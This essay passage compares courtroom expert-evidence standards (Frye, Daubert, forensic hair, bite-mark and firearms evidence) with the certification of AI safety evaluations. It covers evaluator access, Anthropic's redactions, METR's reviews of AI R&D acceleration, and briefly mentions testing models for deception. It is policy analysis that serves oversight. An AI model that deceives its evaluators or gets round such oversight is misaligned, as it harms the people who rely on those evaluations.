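Connecticut switched from Frye to Daubert in May 1997. Across Long Island Sound, the New York counties of Long Island, Brooklyn, Queens and Staten Island kept Frye throughout. These counties served as the control group, showing what might have happened in Connecticut without the switch. Averaging Cheng and Yoon's yearly figures gives these rates:

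| | 1994–1996 | 1998–2000 | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 0.31% | 0.30% | −0.01 |
| New York counties | 0.57% | 0.71% | +0.14 |

The estimated effect of the switch is the difference between the two changes:

−0.01 − 0.14 = −0.15 percentage points

If Connecticut's rate would otherwise have risen as much as New York's, the switch cut removals by about a third. One would expect a drop if lawyers thought Daubert was stricter. Cheng and Yoon found that the difference was not statistically significant and concluded that the switch had no detectable effect. But Connecticut had only about fifty or sixty removals a year, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect.

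They then compared sixteen states from 1994 to 2000, allowing for differences between states and between years. They estimated that following Daubert lowered a state's removal rate by 0.005 percentage points, which is practically nothing, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.18 to +0.17. In a state like Connecticut, with a rate of about 0.3%, Daubert could have halved removals and the effect would still be within that range.

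### The same measure, with the opposite result

Jurs and DeVito thought this finding so odd that they went back to the same databases of almost four million cases. They first tested whether defendants in Frye states removed more cases to federal court once the federal courts had adopted Daubert. In thirteen such states, the share of federal injury cases that had arrived by removal rose from 26% to 33%. They then tested whether removals fell again once a state adopted Daubert itself. Comparing five states that switched with eight that didn't, they estimated that the share was 25% with a state Daubert rule and 30% without one. They concluded that defendants believe Daubert is stricter.

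Their evidence is weaker than the size of the database suggests. All the federal courts switched at once, so the first comparison has no control group, and anything else that raised removals in the 1990s would look like an effect of Daubert. The second result disappeared when they divided removals by state filings, as Cheng and Yoon had, and again when they used a different kind of regression. They also treated each lawsuit as a separate observation, although the second comparison rests on only five rule changes. Having thousands of Tennessee cases can't rule out that something else affected removals there in 1997.

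Jurs and DeVito also accuse Cheng and Yoon of miscounting. They could reproduce the Connecticut and New York counts almost exactly, but only by dropping three categories of lawsuit, one of them labelled "tort product liability". They call this a grave concern because product cases depend heavily on experts, but their footnotes indicate that the other product categories, including personal injury, stayed in, and that the three dropped categories together came to no more than six removals a year in either place. Their objection to the national figures is more serious. For 1995 they found about twice as many removals as Cheng and Yoon in several states. In Kansas, for example, they found a removal rate of 1.02% instead of 0.43%. Cheng and Yoon saw a sharp dip that year and tentatively explained it as defendants' early wariness of Daubert, but it may be the result of missing data.

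Removal rates can mislead in other ways:

- **Other reasons to move.** Defendants may prefer federal court because of its judges, juries or procedures, and those attractions can change over time.
- **Plaintiffs' choices.** A plaintiff can often prevent removal by also suing somebody local, such as the shop that sold the ladder.
- **Lawyers' beliefs.** The rate reflects what lawyers expect judges to do, and they may be wrong.

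Helland and Klick (2012), in *Does Anyone Get Stopped at the Gate?*, looked at which experts lawyers hired, since lawyers might have looked for different experts if a state's judges had become harder to satisfy. Using a large set of state court cases, they found very little evidence that adopting the Daubert standard changed the experts' observable characteristics, even in product cases. But an engineer who started bringing better data to court would look the same in such a dataset.

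### Why the findings conflict

Most studies comparing federal courts before and after 1993 found that judges had become stricter, while most comparing Daubert states with Frye states found little difference. Both findings could be right if Daubert alerted judges everywhere to bad science, including judges in states that kept Frye. Cheng and Yoon favour this explanation. It would also mean that a state gained little by adopting the new wording later, because its judges were already alert to bad science. Jurs and DeVito's results don't fit this explanation well, since defendants would have had less reason to leave Frye courts if the judges there had become just as strict.

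Some of the conflict arises because researchers can see only some rulings. In the criminal appeals that Groscup and colleagues coded, trial judges had admitted 96% of the prosecution's experts and only 8% of the defendants'. Trial judges weren't necessarily that one-sided overall, because convicted defendants appeal when the judge admitted a prosecution expert or excluded one of theirs, while the prosecution generally can't appeal an acquittal. State trial judges, who handle most injury cases, publish very few of their opinions, so researchers can't easily check what happens in ordinary cases.

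Lawyers also change the expert testimony they offer. In the survey by Krafka and colleagues, 48% of lawyers said that since Daubert they had looked more closely at the credentials of experts they might hire, and 40% had become more involved in preparing experts' testimony. This can hide the effect of a stricter test. Suppose lawyers offer 100 experts, 40 of them weak, and judges exclude half of the weak ones. The admission rate is 80%. Then judges start excluding four out of five weak experts, and lawyers respond by offering only 20 weak experts along with the same 60 good ones. Judges now exclude 16 of 80 experts, so the admission rate is still 80%, but the number of weak experts who reach a jury has fallen from 20 to 4.

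An AI regulator's approval rate could be misleading in the same way, because a new rule might work mainly by discouraging developers from submitting poor tests.

### What judges fell back on

Judges given the Daubert factors don't seem to have made much use of the new ones. Groscup and colleagues counted the words that appeals courts spent on each subject, averaged over all the opinions:

| Subject | Before Daubert | After Daubert |
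|---|---|---|
| Rule 702 | 201 | 334 |
| The Daubert decision | 37 | 218 |
| The Frye decision | 136 | 23 |
| General acceptance | 79 | 12 |
| Peer review | 21 | 5 |
| Error rate | 7 | 7 |
| Testability | 5 | 3 |

("Before" includes states that never adopted Daubert, whose courts sometimes discussed it anyway.)

After the change, judges wrote about six times as much about the Daubert decision, but no more about testing or error. They gave general acceptance less than half the space they had before, but still more than any other factor. Connecticut's courts still consider general acceptance important, according to NCJI's *Evidence Standards by State* (2023), so the state is a weak test of how much Daubert can change.

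When Krafka and colleagues asked federal judges in 1998 why they had excluded testimony, the judges, who could give several reasons, most often said that it wasn't relevant (47%), that the witness wasn't qualified (42%) or that it wouldn't help the jury (40%). About a fifth cited unreliable data, 18% unreliable principles or methods, and fewer than 2% the error rate. Fewer than 8% cited a lack of general acceptance, which was the Frye test, so it would be too simple to say that judges went on applying Frye under another name. Groscup and colleagues similarly found that only criteria drawn from the Federal Rules of Evidence were reliably related to the outcome.

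A judge can apply general acceptance and these older grounds without examining a witness's method. She can find out whether he is a cardiologist, for example, or whether cardiologists accept his method. The new factors require her to examine the method itself, and a judge who doesn't understand error rates will avoid relying on one if she can rule on another ground.

### Later changes of rule

Several states have since changed their tests, and some of these changes would make better experiments than Connecticut's. Florida's legislature adopted Daubert in 2013, and the state's highest court went back to Frye in 2018 and then adopted Daubert in 2019. If defence lawyers think Daubert is stricter, removals from Florida should have fallen, risen and fallen again. It is hard to think of another cause for that pattern. New Jersey adopted the Daubert factors for civil cases in 2018 but kept Frye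 in criminal cases until 2023, so a single court system used both tests for almost five years. Maryland's switch is less useful because it came in 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting the courts.

The federal amendment of December 2023 is harder to study, because it took effect in every federal court on the same day. Fifteen years after the previous rewrite, in 2000, Bernstein and Lasker (2015) complained in *Defending Daubert* that many courts were still ignoring the rule or reinterpreting it, and called for another amendment. Lasker's firm defends companies in such cases, so they may have exaggerated, but a rule that judges are free to apply loosely may not change much.

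Cheng and Yoon suggested that reformers who want a test's wording to matter should press for stricter review on appeal, as Faigman and Mueller do. Cheng and Yoon also recommended teaching judges more science.

### What a list of criteria might do for AI

An AI law with listed criteria would probably make officials more demanding. They might ask for more records and reject more tests, just as federal judges excluded more experts in the 1990s. But they could still base their decisions on the evaluator's qualifications or on whether other laboratories use the same test. The FRONTIER Act would allow this. It would require applicants for an auditing licence to describe their staff's qualifications as well as their methods, and officials will find the qualifications easier to check.

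A legislature that wants error rates to count could require the official to record, for each method she approves, how often it misses a dangerous model and who measured that. If nobody has measured it, she would have to say so, even if every laboratory uses the method. Anyone could later go through these records, as Groscup's team went through the appeals, and count how many approvals cited a measured error rate.

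## When an expert community misjudges its own methods

For most of the twentieth century, American crime laboratories had no measured error rates for their methods. Examiners compared fingerprints, bullets, hairs and bite marks, and nearly everyone in each line of work accepted its methods. When outside scientists checked, they found fairly good evidence for fingerprint comparison and little or none for the others. This history is the strongest argument against simply deferring to the people who use a method for a living.

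### How bite marks and hairs won acceptance

In People v. Marx (1975), a California appeals court considered testimony from dentists who had compared a wound on a homicide victim's nose with the defendant's teeth. The judges acknowledged that there was no established science of identifying people by their bites, but they allowed the testimony because jurors could look at the photographs and casts for themselves. Courts elsewhere cited the decision, and in 1976 a group of dentists founded a board to certify specialists. When a judge asked whether the method was generally accepted, a dentist could then point to certified colleagues and earlier rulings without knowing how often such comparisons were wrong.

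In Virginia, six forensic dentists linked a sailor, Keith Harward, to the bites on a rape victim's legs. Harward spent 33 years in prison before DNA tests cleared him in 2016. All six dentists used the same untested method, so their errors were correlated, and their agreement was little stronger as evidence than one dentist's opinion.

*Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023) describes two steps in hair comparison. First, the examiner looks through a microscope at more than 20 features of a hair from the crime scene and decides whether they are consistent with the suspect's hairs. Then the examiner tells the jury what that result means, which depends on how many other people's hairs would also have been consistent, a number nobody knew.

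By 1976 a leading researcher had concluded that an examiner comparing hairs could say only that the suspect might be the source. In 1985, at a symposium the FBI hosted, the forensic scientist Peter DeForest objected to experts who reported only this possibility but then told juries they had never found two people's hairs alike in thousands of comparisons. The FBI adopted no formal guidance afterwards. Over 25 years it trained several hundred state and local examiners in courses that included some of the same flawed language.

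Garrett's *Bad Hair* (2016) describes the 1980 murder trial of Santae Tribble, a teenager with several alibi witnesses. The prosecution had a police informant and an FBI analyst who had compared hairs from the killer's stocking mask. In 2012, DNA tests showed that none of the hairs was Tribble's and that one had come from a dog.

### The FBI's review of its hair testimony

After DNA evidence cleared three men whom FBI hair examiners had helped convict, the FBI and the Justice Department agreed to review old testimony, working with two groups that represent defendants. Their joint announcement, the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), gave the first results, and Cole and colleagues report the figures from 2018.

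| What the FBI reviewed | Number | With erroneous statements |
|---|---|---|
| Trial testimony against defendants, by March 2015 | 268 | 257 (96%) |
| Death-penalty cases among these | 35 | 33 (94%) |
| Trial testimony, by June 2018 | 484 | 450 (93%) |
| Laboratory reports, by June 2018 | 1,729 | 856 (50%) |

Twenty-six of the 28 examiners had made such statements in testimony or reports. States had already executed nine of the defendants in the death-penalty cases.

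A statement counted as "erroneous" if it overstated the evidence, which examiners did by implying that the hair could only be the defendant's, giving odds that no data supported, or citing their long experience as though it measured their accuracy. The FBI did not check whether the hairs came from the defendants, so the 96% is not the rate of false matches. Cole and colleagues think that examiners overstated more in court than in their reports mainly because they wanted to help win the trial, though testimony is also longer and leaves more room for mistakes.

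The best evidence on false matches in microscopic hair comparison is an FBI study from 2002. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) describes how FBI scientists used DNA to recheck hairs that the laboratory had found microscopically indistinguishable. In 9 of 80 cases (11%), the hairs came from different people.

Even an error rate of 11% among matches can understate the danger to an innocent suspect. Suppose the police usually have the right person, so that of 100 hairs, 80 are the suspect's and 20 are somebody else's. An examiner who matches 72 of the 80 and 9 of the 20 is wrong in 9 of his 81 matches, or 11%. But he has matched 45% of the hairs that were not the suspect's.

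More careful wording would not have solved the problem. Cole and colleagues count at least 129 people whom courts falsely convicted partly because of hair comparison. Where state or local experts testified, 61% stayed within the limits the FBI now considers appropriate, saying for example that a hair was "consistent with" the defendant's. Because all of these cases ended in false convictions, they can't show how often cautious testimony misleads juries, but they do show that it can.

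### The 2009 and 2016 reports

Congress asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, to study forensic science. A federal appeals judge and a biostatistician chaired the committee that wrote *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009). According to the National Academies' *'Badly Fragmented' Forensic Science System Needs Overhaul* (2009), the committee found that nobody had rigorously shown that any method except nuclear DNA analysis could consistently link evidence to a particular source. It also rejected fingerprint examiners' claims of zero error, since an examiner could confuse two people's prints even if everyone's are unique.

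In 2015 President Obama asked PCAST what more scientists could do to help ensure that forensic evidence is valid. Its report set out criteria that any method for matching a sample to a source should meet. The main one is "foundational validity". Studies must have shown that the same examiner gets the same answer twice (repeatability), that different examiners agree (reproducibility) and that the answers are right (accuracy), all at measured levels that suit the intended use. PCAST separates this from "validity as applied", which means that the particular examiner can use the method reliably and did so in the case at hand.

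PCAST accepts only "black-box" studies for methods that depend on an examiner's judgement. In these studies, researchers give many examiners many pairs of samples whose true sources the researchers know, and count the wrong answers. PCAST requires more than one study, because another group has to be able to reproduce the result.

| Method | Foundationally valid in 2016? | False matches |
|---|---|---|
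| DNA from one person or a simple mixture | Yes | Very rare by chance; human error is much commoner |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Not by an examiner's judgement; some software, within narrow limits | No single figure |
| Fingerprints | Yes | 1 in 604 (perhaps 1 in 306) in an FBI study; 1 in 24 (perhaps 1 in 18) in another laboratory's |
| Firearms | Not yet: only one suitable study | 1 in 66 (perhaps 1 in 46) |
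| Bite marks | No, and unlikely ever to be | Typically above 1 in 10 |
| Shoe prints, matched to one particular shoe | No: no suitable studies | Unknown |

The first figure in each pair is the best estimate, and the second allows for the limited number of comparisons in the study. PCAST found that the studies the Justice Department had cited did not establish the validity of hair comparison, though it did not fully evaluate the method. The department accepts that comparing hairs under a microscope "cannot be a basis for personal identification".

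Even a measured error rate depends on how inconclusive answers are counted, so anyone who asks for the rate should also ask about them. In the firearms study, examiners compared 2,178 pairs of cartridge cases from different guns, wrongly matched 22 of them and called 735 inconclusive. PCAST left out the inconclusive answers, which gives an error rate of 22 in 1,443, or about 1 in 66. Counting them as correct would give 1 in 99.

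### Why the practitioners hadn't noticed

Many forensic examiners rarely learn whether a match was right, so thirty years of practice may make them more confident without making them more accurate. Skene (2018), in *Up to the Courts*, contrasts them with a mechanic who wrongly blames the fuel pump and finds out when the car still won't start.

A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million cases, because the agency knew of only one mistake. Skene also retells a story from Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, who asked a firearms examiner for his error rate. The examiner said it was zero because "in every case I've testified, the guy's been convicted".

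The firearms examiners' written standard had the same weakness. It allows an examiner to declare that two marks came from the same tool when they are in "sufficient agreement", meaning that the chance another tool made the mark is small enough to count as a "practical impossibility". When PCAST pointed out that this was circular, the FBI Laboratory replied by defining practical impossibility as the certainty that comes with sufficient agreement. Examiners could all follow this standard and agree on every case without anyone learning how often they were wrong.

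### The reply from prosecutors and examiners

The National District Attorneys Association (NDAA, 2016) accused PCAST of "pervasive bias and lack of independence". It said PCAST wanted people without a stake to do the testing, even though some PCAST members had a stake themselves. Koehler (2018) replies in *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* that few of the members worked mainly on forensic science. Eric Lander, who led the study, had once testified for the defence in a DNA case, but he had also co-written an article declaring the DNA controversy over.

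The prosecutors and the FBI also said that PCAST had ignored many published studies. PCAST invited them to name any that met its criteria, and addressed the objections in an addendum (PCAST, 2017). Koehler reports that nobody produced one and that the FBI eventually conceded there were none. The prosecutors' association then argued that scientific standards don't fully apply because these methods are partly technical. Kumho Tire had already ruled out that argument by holding that the judge's duty covers all expert testimony.

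Other objections were better. Associations of crime laboratory directors and examiners reasonably wanted practitioners to help design the studies, because practitioners know what real evidence looks like. The FBI Laboratory had led the way in testing fingerprint examiners after the 2009 report, and PCAST praised it. Some critics also called PCAST's threshold arbitrary. Skene points out that evidence of validity builds up from study to study, with no fixed point at which a method becomes valid. Under PCAST's rule, firearms analysis failed with one good study and might have passed with two, though the examiners' skill would have been the same.

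### Judges admitted it too

This history gives supporters of Daubert little comfort. Federal judges had listed criteria from 1993, including error rate, but went on admitting nearly all of this evidence. According to *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, in most reported criminal cases, trial judges rarely excluded or restricted prosecution experts and appeals courts routinely upheld their rulings. In 2003 one federal appeals court refused to make fingerprint testimony wait for more research, saying that this would "make the best the enemy of the good".

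Koehler notes that forensic examiners cite decades of court rulings as proof that their methods work, although many of those courts had asked only whether the methods were generally accepted. This reasoning is circular, because those judges had admitted the methods on the basis of practitioners' own acceptance of them.

Individual judges sometimes did better. In 1995 a federal judge in Oklahoma reviewed the case of Ron Williamson, who had come within days of execution. The judge applied the Daubert factors and found hair comparison unreliable, twenty years before the FBI announced the results of its review. An appeals court ruled that the judge had used the wrong legal test for that kind of case, but ordered a new trial on another ground. DNA evidence cleared Williamson in 1999.

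The general acceptance test, also called the Frye test, worked well at least once. In 1989 a judge in New York, which uses that test, excluded DNA results because the laboratory had not followed sound procedures. According to PCAST, scientists then worked together to develop reliable methods, and DNA analysis became the most trusted forensic technique. A certifier who rejects a weak AI safety evaluation may likewise get a better one.

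Since 2016, judges have tended to limit this evidence rather than exclude it. Some let a firearms examiner describe similarities but not say how likely another gun was to have made the marks. In 2023 Maryland's highest court ruled, by four votes to three, that an examiner should not have testified without qualification that bullets came from the defendant's gun. In 2025 an Oregon appeals court found that prosecutors had not shown that firearms examiners' usual method was scientifically valid. Under the note to the 2023 amendment of Rule 702, judges should get an estimate of a forensic method's error rate where possible, and experts should avoid claiming complete certainty for subjective methods. Even so, many courts still let firearms examiners identify a particular gun.

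One of the judges Petroff interviewed thinks a judge who passes every close question to the jury has given up gatekeeping. Limiting testimony does the same thing to a lesser degree, and the hair cases suggest that jurors may not notice the limits.

### Which community to ask

The correction came from geneticists, statisticians and other scientists outside the crime laboratories. Koehler therefore proposes that judges keep Daubert but rely on the broader scientific community to tell them whether anyone has properly tested a method. They could start from the 2009 and 2016 reports, or appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706. A forensic examiner would not count as neutral. Koehler says no judge would rely on a polygraph examiner's opinion of the polygraph. In 1923, the D.C. Circuit likewise considered the views of physiologists and psychologists rather than those of people who gave lie-detector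 tests.

Cheng conceded that his rule would have done nothing about bite marks until outside scientists broke the practitioners' consensus. The rule can survive if "the expert community" means scientists who know how to measure a method's accuracy. A judge who deferred to those scientists in 2009 would have been right about bite marks. Faigman's approach would have reached the same result, because the scientists were applying criteria much like Daubert's. The two sides disagree less about forensic science than about who has the authority to say that a field's opinion of itself isn't enough.

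Koehler's proposal works only if outsiders have studied the methods in question. Courts admitted bite-mark evidence for more than thirty years before a national scientific body examined the whole field, because few academics had a reason to study bite marks. It's also easy to choose outsiders who know too little. A statistician can't tell that a study lacks realistic samples unless someone tells her what real samples look like. Two reports also may not represent all of science, though Koehler answers that critics should then produce leading scientists who have studied the question and disagree with the reports.

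PCAST wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had no stake in the result, to evaluate forensic methods every year. The 2009 committee had wanted a new independent institute and insisted that it be outside the Justice Department, whose main job is enforcing the law. Congress never created that institute. NIST published a review of bite mark analysis in 2023 and found no support for the method's three main premises.

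### Psychological tests in court

A study of psychologists suggests that the problem extends beyond forensic examiners, so their employment, mostly by police laboratories, may not fully explain it. Neal, Slobogin and colleagues (2019), in *Psychological Assessments in Legal Contexts*, collected 364 tests that psychologists say they use in legal cases, such as measures of intelligence, personality or the risk of violence. The team, which included PCAST adviser Faigman, looked up whether researchers had tested each one, whether the field accepted it, and what specialist reviewers thought of its technical quality.

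| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Somebody had tested the tool empirically | about 90% |
| The team could clearly identify it as generally accepted | about 67% |
| Reviews of its technical quality were generally favourable | about 40% |

If the last two figures cover the same tests, then at least 27 of every 100 were accepted without having good reviews. General acceptance was only weakly related to good reviews, so a judge could have inferred little about a test's quality from its acceptance among psychologists. Psychologists also wrote the reviews, so the people who used the tests and the people who reviewed them disagreed within one profession.

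The team also read 372 court cases from 2016 to 2018 that involved such tests. Daubert relies on opposing lawyers to find flaws in the evidence, but they challenged it in only 19 cases (5.1%) and almost never challenged the weakest tests. About a third of the challenges succeeded, so judges excluded a test in fewer than 2% of cases.

These figures don't show that the remaining tests were bad. Some had mixed reviews or none, and a test with modest reviews may still be the best one available. But the 90% figure is also a poor guide to quality, since a tool counts as tested even if it did badly.

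### Signs that an outsider can check

Someone who can't judge a method can still find out how its practitioners came to agree on it. Four questions are especially useful for this, and a certifier could ask AI evaluators the same questions.

*Do the people who agree earn their living from the method?* Nearly all experts do, including good cardiologists, so shared income alone is only a weak reason to doubt them. It is a stronger reason if nobody without that income has tested the method. The National Research Council's 2009 committee on forensic science worried that even research offices inside the Justice Department might be subject to "subtle contextual biases".

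*Does anyone test the experts without warning?* Airport security officials send luggage containing fake weapons through their own checkpoints to see how often screeners miss them. Forensic examiners usually know when they are being tested, and people perform differently when they know. The tests may also be too easy. The president of their leading American supplier said publicly that "Easy tests are favored by the community". Blind testing is possible, since Houston's crime laboratory has slipped test samples into its normal work, but Skene reports that many laboratories find it hard to disguise them.

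An outsider can ask whether a profession keeps a record of its mistakes, who searches for them, what they found last year, and whether anyone else can see the data. A profession that knows of only one mistake in 11 million cases has probably not looked. The National Institute of Justice reports that in 2013 the body that accredited crime laboratories encouraged them to review their old hair testimony but did not require it. The FBI did carry out a review, but Cole and colleagues complain that it has never published the transcripts or even the names of the cases.

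Some forensic examiners thought people without forensic training could not assess their methods at all. This was worrying because it rules out nearly every critic in advance. The sharp replies to PCAST were less of a concern, since scientists often argue. PCAST proposed giving statisticians and measurement scientists from outside the field the power to reject the field's draft standards. An outsider can ask whether a field gives such people a vote on its standards.

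Fingerprint examiners would have answered most of these questions badly in 2000. Their method turned out to work, though far less reliably than they had claimed. So a certifier who gets four bad answers can't conclude that the method is worthless. She should stop counting the practitioners' agreement as evidence and ask for them to be tested on cases where someone else already knows the answers.

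## Do AI evaluators agree enough to be deferred to?

Forensic examiners had certification boards, written standards and decades of agreement before anyone measured how often they were wrong. The people who evaluate frontier (the most capable) AI models have very little of this, and most of their organisations are only a few years old. Before deferring to them, a certifier would have to find out who they are, how much developers let them see and whether they can publish what they find.

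### Who tests the models, and on what terms

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Their teams can use unreleased models, look inside them and train them further on a task. Each developer then decides what to put in the system card, a long document it publishes with each major model.

Outsiders usually see much less. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most third-party assessments relied on public information and products. Developers that gave assessors more access did so through one-off contracts whose terms were rarely public, and could influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

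METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has worked under several sets of terms in one year. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days with the model, Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one staff interview. Nobody paid METR. It drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed that METR review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

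In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people got company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Evaluators who work on its computers in its offices can't be fully independent operationally, but it's hard to see how else they would get the evidence.

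Apollo Research, a London group, specialises in testing whether models deceive their users or developers. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models.

| Evaluator | Typical access | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Everything, including unreleased models | The developer | The developer |
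| METR | From ten days with a model to months of internal data and interviews | Donors; developers supply free use of models | METR, subject to the developer's edits or redactions |
| Apollo Research | Early versions of models, by contract | Grants and clients | Depends on the contract |
| UK AI Security Institute | Early versions, by voluntary agreement | British taxpayers | The institute, within its agreement with the developer |
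| CAISI | Early versions, by voluntary agreement | American taxpayers | The agency, within its agreement with the developer |
| Academics | Mostly public versions | Grants and universities | The academics |

Academics can publish almost anything but have the least access. Other evaluators depend on a developer's goodwill for their next round of access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR has admitted that its willingness to criticise redactions could lose it access in future.

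### What evaluators have agreed in writing

Several documents and projects look like evidence of consensus, but different people produced them and they agree on different things.

In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests, written by government staff, and invited public comments. Comments help catch mistakes, but the guidance is still the agency's own view. The UK institute's main contribution has been Inspect, an open-source testing framework that lets different teams run the same test in the same way. Evaluators outside the British government use it too. Shared software makes results easier to compare, but a flaw in it would affect everyone who uses it.

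The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) comes closest to having a formal procedure for consensus. National delegations, which include many company employees, negotiate a text and vote on it. ISO doesn't require unanimity, only that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial point. Its best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation should manage AI, including assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and keeping records, but a developer could follow it and still test its model with forty easy hacking tasks.

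In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes also worked together, running the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 to learn how far differences in method would change the scores, which is PCAST's question about reproducibility. The tests covered general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages, but not whether a model can help somebody attack a hospital.

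The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to the consensus reports that Cheng wants courts to use. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led more than 100 experts in writing the 2026 edition. More than thirty countries, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominated an advisory panel that commented on drafts, but the writers decided what went in. The experts concluded that tests run before a model's release don't reliably predict how it will behave in use.

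METR has reported the same limit in its own work. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's capability, but the tasks were too easy to provide one. METR still concluded that the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend and partly because of a little extra evidence from Anthropic. That may well have been right, but since the test hadn't settled the matter, a certifier who relied on the conclusion would have been deferring to METR's judgement and not to an accepted method.

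The best-documented agreement among evaluators is about what their tests can't show. If a developer claims that its model cannot hack a hospital because the model failed some tasks, a certifier can cite that agreement as good authority for not accepting the claim.

### Standards without a standard-setting process

American laws and bills already refer to "industry-consensus best practices" and "widely-accepted" practices, as though these had been established. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that policymakers often treat AI evaluations as standards before experts have reached a consensus on them. They start from NIST's definition of a documentary standard, which must be technical and reached by consensus among experts in the subject, often through a recognised body. AI evaluations are technical, but they have not gone through that consensus process.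 When the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute in June 2025, it put "Standards" in the new name and made evaluations central to the work.

Abdu and Jacobs also complain that evaluations move authority from people who know about consumer protection, privacy or medicine to people who know about AI. A language model can pass the bar exam without being able to practise law, and it takes a lawyer to explain the difference. A hacking test that no penetration tester has looked at could shift authority in the same way. Abdu and Jacobs add that the companies selling AI also design and promote many of the tests.

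Treating companies' statements about safety testing as mainly marketing goes too far, since some evaluations embarrass the developer. Interested parties also take part in formal standard-setting, as the European drafting bodies show, but formal procedures leave a record of who took part, who objected and how the committee answered. Without such a record, an official who has to interpret "widely accepted" in a statute has little choice but to ask the companies.

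### Anthropic, METR and a factor of two

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that the danger of catastrophe from its models is low. The reports cover, among other dangers, AI taking over research and development, including the research that produces the next models. METR's reviews of these arguments show that two expert groups can agree on a conclusion and still disagree about the evidence for it.

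In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models, relying partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) thought the survey was weak evidence about the risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of information that had come out since, including its own tests. So the conclusion was probably true but the case for it was inadequate, and a certifier has to judge the two separately.

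METR reached its conclusion by assessing each major claim in a risk report on three dimensions, one of which is whether the developer has supplied adequate information. It did not poll its colleagues. This is a case of experts applying listed criteria, which is the top right cell of the table in the first section.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) started a sharper dispute. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that a figure above two was plausible. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and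 suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny. The main thing the public did not learn was that the company had doubts, which mattered because Anthropic had an "early warning threshold" for this danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

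METR published the review on 5 November, together with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For the assessment, METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

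Some of the public evidence comes from Bot Mutiny, which reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a composite benchmark had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work.

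Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could list what it had seen but not describe it. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that readers would have to trust its judgement more than it would like. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job at Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

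Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met its threshold. It said it based this on its expected future models and overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

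Part of the dispute was about what the number measured. METR's "twice as fast" includes every cause of the acceleration, and METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. Anthropic's August statement was about the speedup from AI alone, and it described the summer, while METR's figure describes October. Evans's warning about wording was that two careful organisations can accept the same data and give different answers to what sounds like one question.

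People without access had formed quite different views. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He was surprised that the finding had surprised so many people, including METR's team. A certifier who polled the whole field in September might have found a solid majority for a figure that the few people with inside data would soon think too low. Experts can't correct a mistake as a group if most of them haven't seen the evidence against it.

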